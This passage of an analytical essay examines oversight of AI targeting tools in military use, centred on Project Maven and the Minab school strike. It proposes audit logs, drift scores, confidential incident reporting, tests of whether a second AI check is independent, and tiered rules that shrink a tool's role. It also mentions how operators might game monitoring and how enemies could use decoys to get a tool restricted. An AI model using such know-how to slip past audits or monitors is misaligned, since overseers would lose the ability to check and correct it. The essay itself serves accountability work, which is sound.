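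The military could send a short technical notice within days to other units that use the same software, before anyone has determined fault. The notice might tell them, for example, to check when anyone last confirmed a building's use. Cleared auditors from outside the chain of command could examine the full data and publish overall error rates. The military has good reason to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew that a detector fails under netting would use netting, but the people who use the detector need those details most.

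Even an auditor with security clearance can do little if the records do not show which strikes used AI. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* raises this problem about the 2024 strikes in Iraq. A useful log would identify the model version, the sources and their dates, the output and its confidence score, the person's decision, and any later evidence about whether it was right. It should also record who opened the underlying file, which would show if nobody looked at it but not whether someone who opened it read it carefully.

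### Drift and replacement models

A tool's reliability can decline gradually as the enemy adapts or the season changes. Monthly samples may not reveal this quickly. A fall from 78 to 70 percent between two samples of 200 could still be chance. A running score is more sensitive to a slow decline because it carries evidence over from one month to the next:

new score = old score + (1 if the output is wrong, 0 if it is right) − 0.26, but never below 0

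The 0.26 is halfway between the old error rate of 22 percent and a rate of 30 percent, which the unit would want to know about. While the error rate stays at 22 percent, the score tends to return to zero. At 30 percent, it rises by about 4 for every 100 outputs. The unit chooses the score at which it will investigate, and a lower threshold means more false alarms.

When a new model replaces an old one, it can score better overall and still make errors the old one didn't. Suppose testers run both models on the same 200 cases, and the new one corrects 24 of the old model's errors but gets 16 cases wrong that the old one got right. The new model gets 164 cases right, up from 156, but operators who had learned the old model's weaknesses now face 16 unfamiliar errors. Refresher training should cover those 16 cases.

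Experts cited in a Royal Australian Air Force study guide on the Iran campaign say the Pentagon lacks the people and equipment for these comparisons. Introducing tools in phases can reduce the workload. The War on the Rocks article on miscalibrated trust recommends using AI in training and other events before full certification. It cites an Air Force electronic warfare wing that plans to use machine learning to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software long before any system adjusts to threats by itself.

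### Careers and incident reports

An officer whose unit reports 30 errors can look worse than one whose unit reports none, even if both units made 30. Officers who don't report errors are then more likely to be promoted, and the programme office receives a record that makes the tool look more reliable than it is.

Aviation has a partial remedy. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar system for AI tools could collect near misses, such as a label that a second analyst rejected just before a strike. It would have to exclude recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing, and a separate investigation would still have to determine who was responsible for any deaths.

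The number of reports is a poor measure of a tool's reliability, because it rises when people become more willing to report. Comparing reports with the random audit is more informative. If the audit finds 44 wrong labels and operators had already reported 11 of them, the unit reports about a quarter of such errors. Commanders could earn credit for raising that share, which would make candour less damaging to them.

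War on the Rocks also recommends continuously monitoring operators along with the AI, as air forces monitor aircrew. This would catch an analyst who has stopped opening files. But if the results go straight into personnel records, analysts may learn to keep every file open just long enough to pass the check.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by The Yeshiva World. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

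More AI is a reasonable response if part of the earlier problem was that people thought Maven already flagged stale or inconsistent intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's report that some Central Command staff had expected it to do so. The piece comes from a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the findings it relays. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, reports that one official involved in the internal review said staff had been sure of their intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of being too sure.

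The new function brings Maven closer to what those staff expected, but it could also raise expectations further. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", but it says the new function can "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The two statements are compatible, since a company can supply a helpful check without accepting responsibility for what the check misses. But an analyst who hears only the second may conclude that somebody else is now looking for outdated records. The reports of the changes give no figure for how many such records the function catches.

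### Is the second check independent?

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned targets have dangerously outdated records and human reviewers catch ten. An AI check that catches 70 percent of outdated records will leave three of the remaining ten, provided that it does just as well on the ones the reviewers missed. If it works from the same outdated information as the reviewers, it might catch only two of the ten and leave eight, which its 70 percent success rate on outdated records in general would not reveal.

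A large part of the problem at Minab was that reviewers relied on the same information. Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Another person or model reading the same record would probably have reached the same answer.

The added open-source intelligence is therefore the most promising of the changes. According to Erfan, a 2018 satellite image of the school showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A model that examined this image before reading the military's description of the site would have had a fair chance of recognising a school, but if it had read "Revolutionary Guard facility" first, it might have been more likely to identify a parade ground. Open sources also have gaps. For example, a village clinic may have no website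 and no distinctive roof.

The new check and the original recommendation also come from the same company's platform, so they may share databases, models or assumptions about what matters. Testers could measure how independent they are by planting outdated records, collecting the ones that human reviewers miss, and running the new check on only those.

False flags could weaken the check. If the check flags 5 percent of the 980 good records and seven of the ten remaining bad ones, it will raise 49 false flags and seven true ones. Analysts who find that seven out of eight flags are wrong may start to dismiss them without reading them.

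An accurate flag also has to lead to a correction. According to The Decoder, the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school never led to one. Maven cannot change the military's authoritative databases by itself, so an outdated entry can return the next time someone builds a target list. A flag should block the target until a named person resolves it with dated evidence and someone updates the original record.

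### Approvals that outpace verification

On 16 September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

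No one on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could not produce official figures on how long verification takes. Arithmetic still supports the concern. Project Maven has a claimed rate of 5,000 targets a day, according to a War on the Rocks article about the Pentagon's AI policy. Checking each target for even five minutes would take 52 eight-hour shifts a day. A large command could staff those shifts, but five minutes is not long to work out what goes on in a building.

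A command can measure this problem directly:

verification share = approved targets with recent, independent evidence ÷ all approved targets

If a headquarters approves 300 targets a day and can verify 120, it can verify 40 percent of its approvals. Without that figure, all 300 approvals look the same in the records. With it, the headquarters could decide to approve fewer targets, assign more reviewers or openly accept the risk.

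Some parts of a decision are harder to verify than others. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, says that militaries are using AI to help choose targets and weapons and to judge how many civilian casualties a strike can justify. A reviewer can check whether a building is a school, but can't check in the same way whether a model gave the right weight to the children inside.

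The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The extension would close a gap in the rules, but requiring human judgement does little if the person has only ten seconds to decide and no independent evidence.

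### Reducing a tool's permitted role

When an audit goes badly, people who depend on a tool will find reasons to keep using it. It is easier to restrict the tool if the command has set the rules in advance. A set of permissions might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Permitted role | What people may do with the output | Lower end of the uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Put it in a target file after one analyst's review | 80% or more |
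| Evidence with corroboration | Put it in a target file if an independent source agrees | 60% to 79% |
| Cue | Use it only to decide where to look | 30% to 59% |
| Trial | Nothing, while testers continue to score the output | Below 30%, or no current evidence |

In the audit of 200 labels, the lower end of the range was 84 percent in open country and 38 percent in towns. The tool's output would still count as evidence in open country but only as a cue in towns. A command that used only the overall range, which had a lower end of 72 percent, would require corroboration everywhere, which is too strict for open country and too lenient for towns.

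Using the lower end of the range gives a smaller role to a tool with little evidence behind it. If 18 of 20 labels in fog are right, the rate is 90 percent but the range begins at about 70 percent, so each label still needs a second source. People who want the tool to have a larger role therefore have a reason to collect more cases.

A few further rules would help:

- The role shrinks immediately after an untested model update, a serious unexplained error or a missed audit. Nobody has to prove first that the tool has become worse.
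- If users' estimates exceed the measured rate by more than a set amount, say 15 points, their outputs need corroboration until a new round shows that the gap has closed.
- The tool regains a role only after two good samples in a row, so that a result near the threshold does not change the rules every month.
- An office outside the unit decides when to restore the role. A commander may override a restriction in an emergency, but has to sign the override, which expires after a fixed time.

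Independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues in *Military AI* that some of this should happen within the software, with a system's authority to act on its own shrinking automatically when a case falls outside its tested conditions or its calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes. He points out that a buyer can write this requirement into a contract and audit it, whereas nobody can enforce an instruction to trust a machine appropriately. Automatic limits work only when the software can recognise a doubtful case, so they cannot replace regular audits.

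An enemy who learned the rules for restricting a tool could also use decoys to get a good one restricted. Restricting the tool only for the affected task and area would reduce the damage. The command needs to know how well its analysts do without the tool. If analysts working alone correctly identify 40 percent of vehicles in towns, withdrawing a tool that is right 50 percent of the time will increase the number of mistakes unless the unit also strikes fewer targets there.
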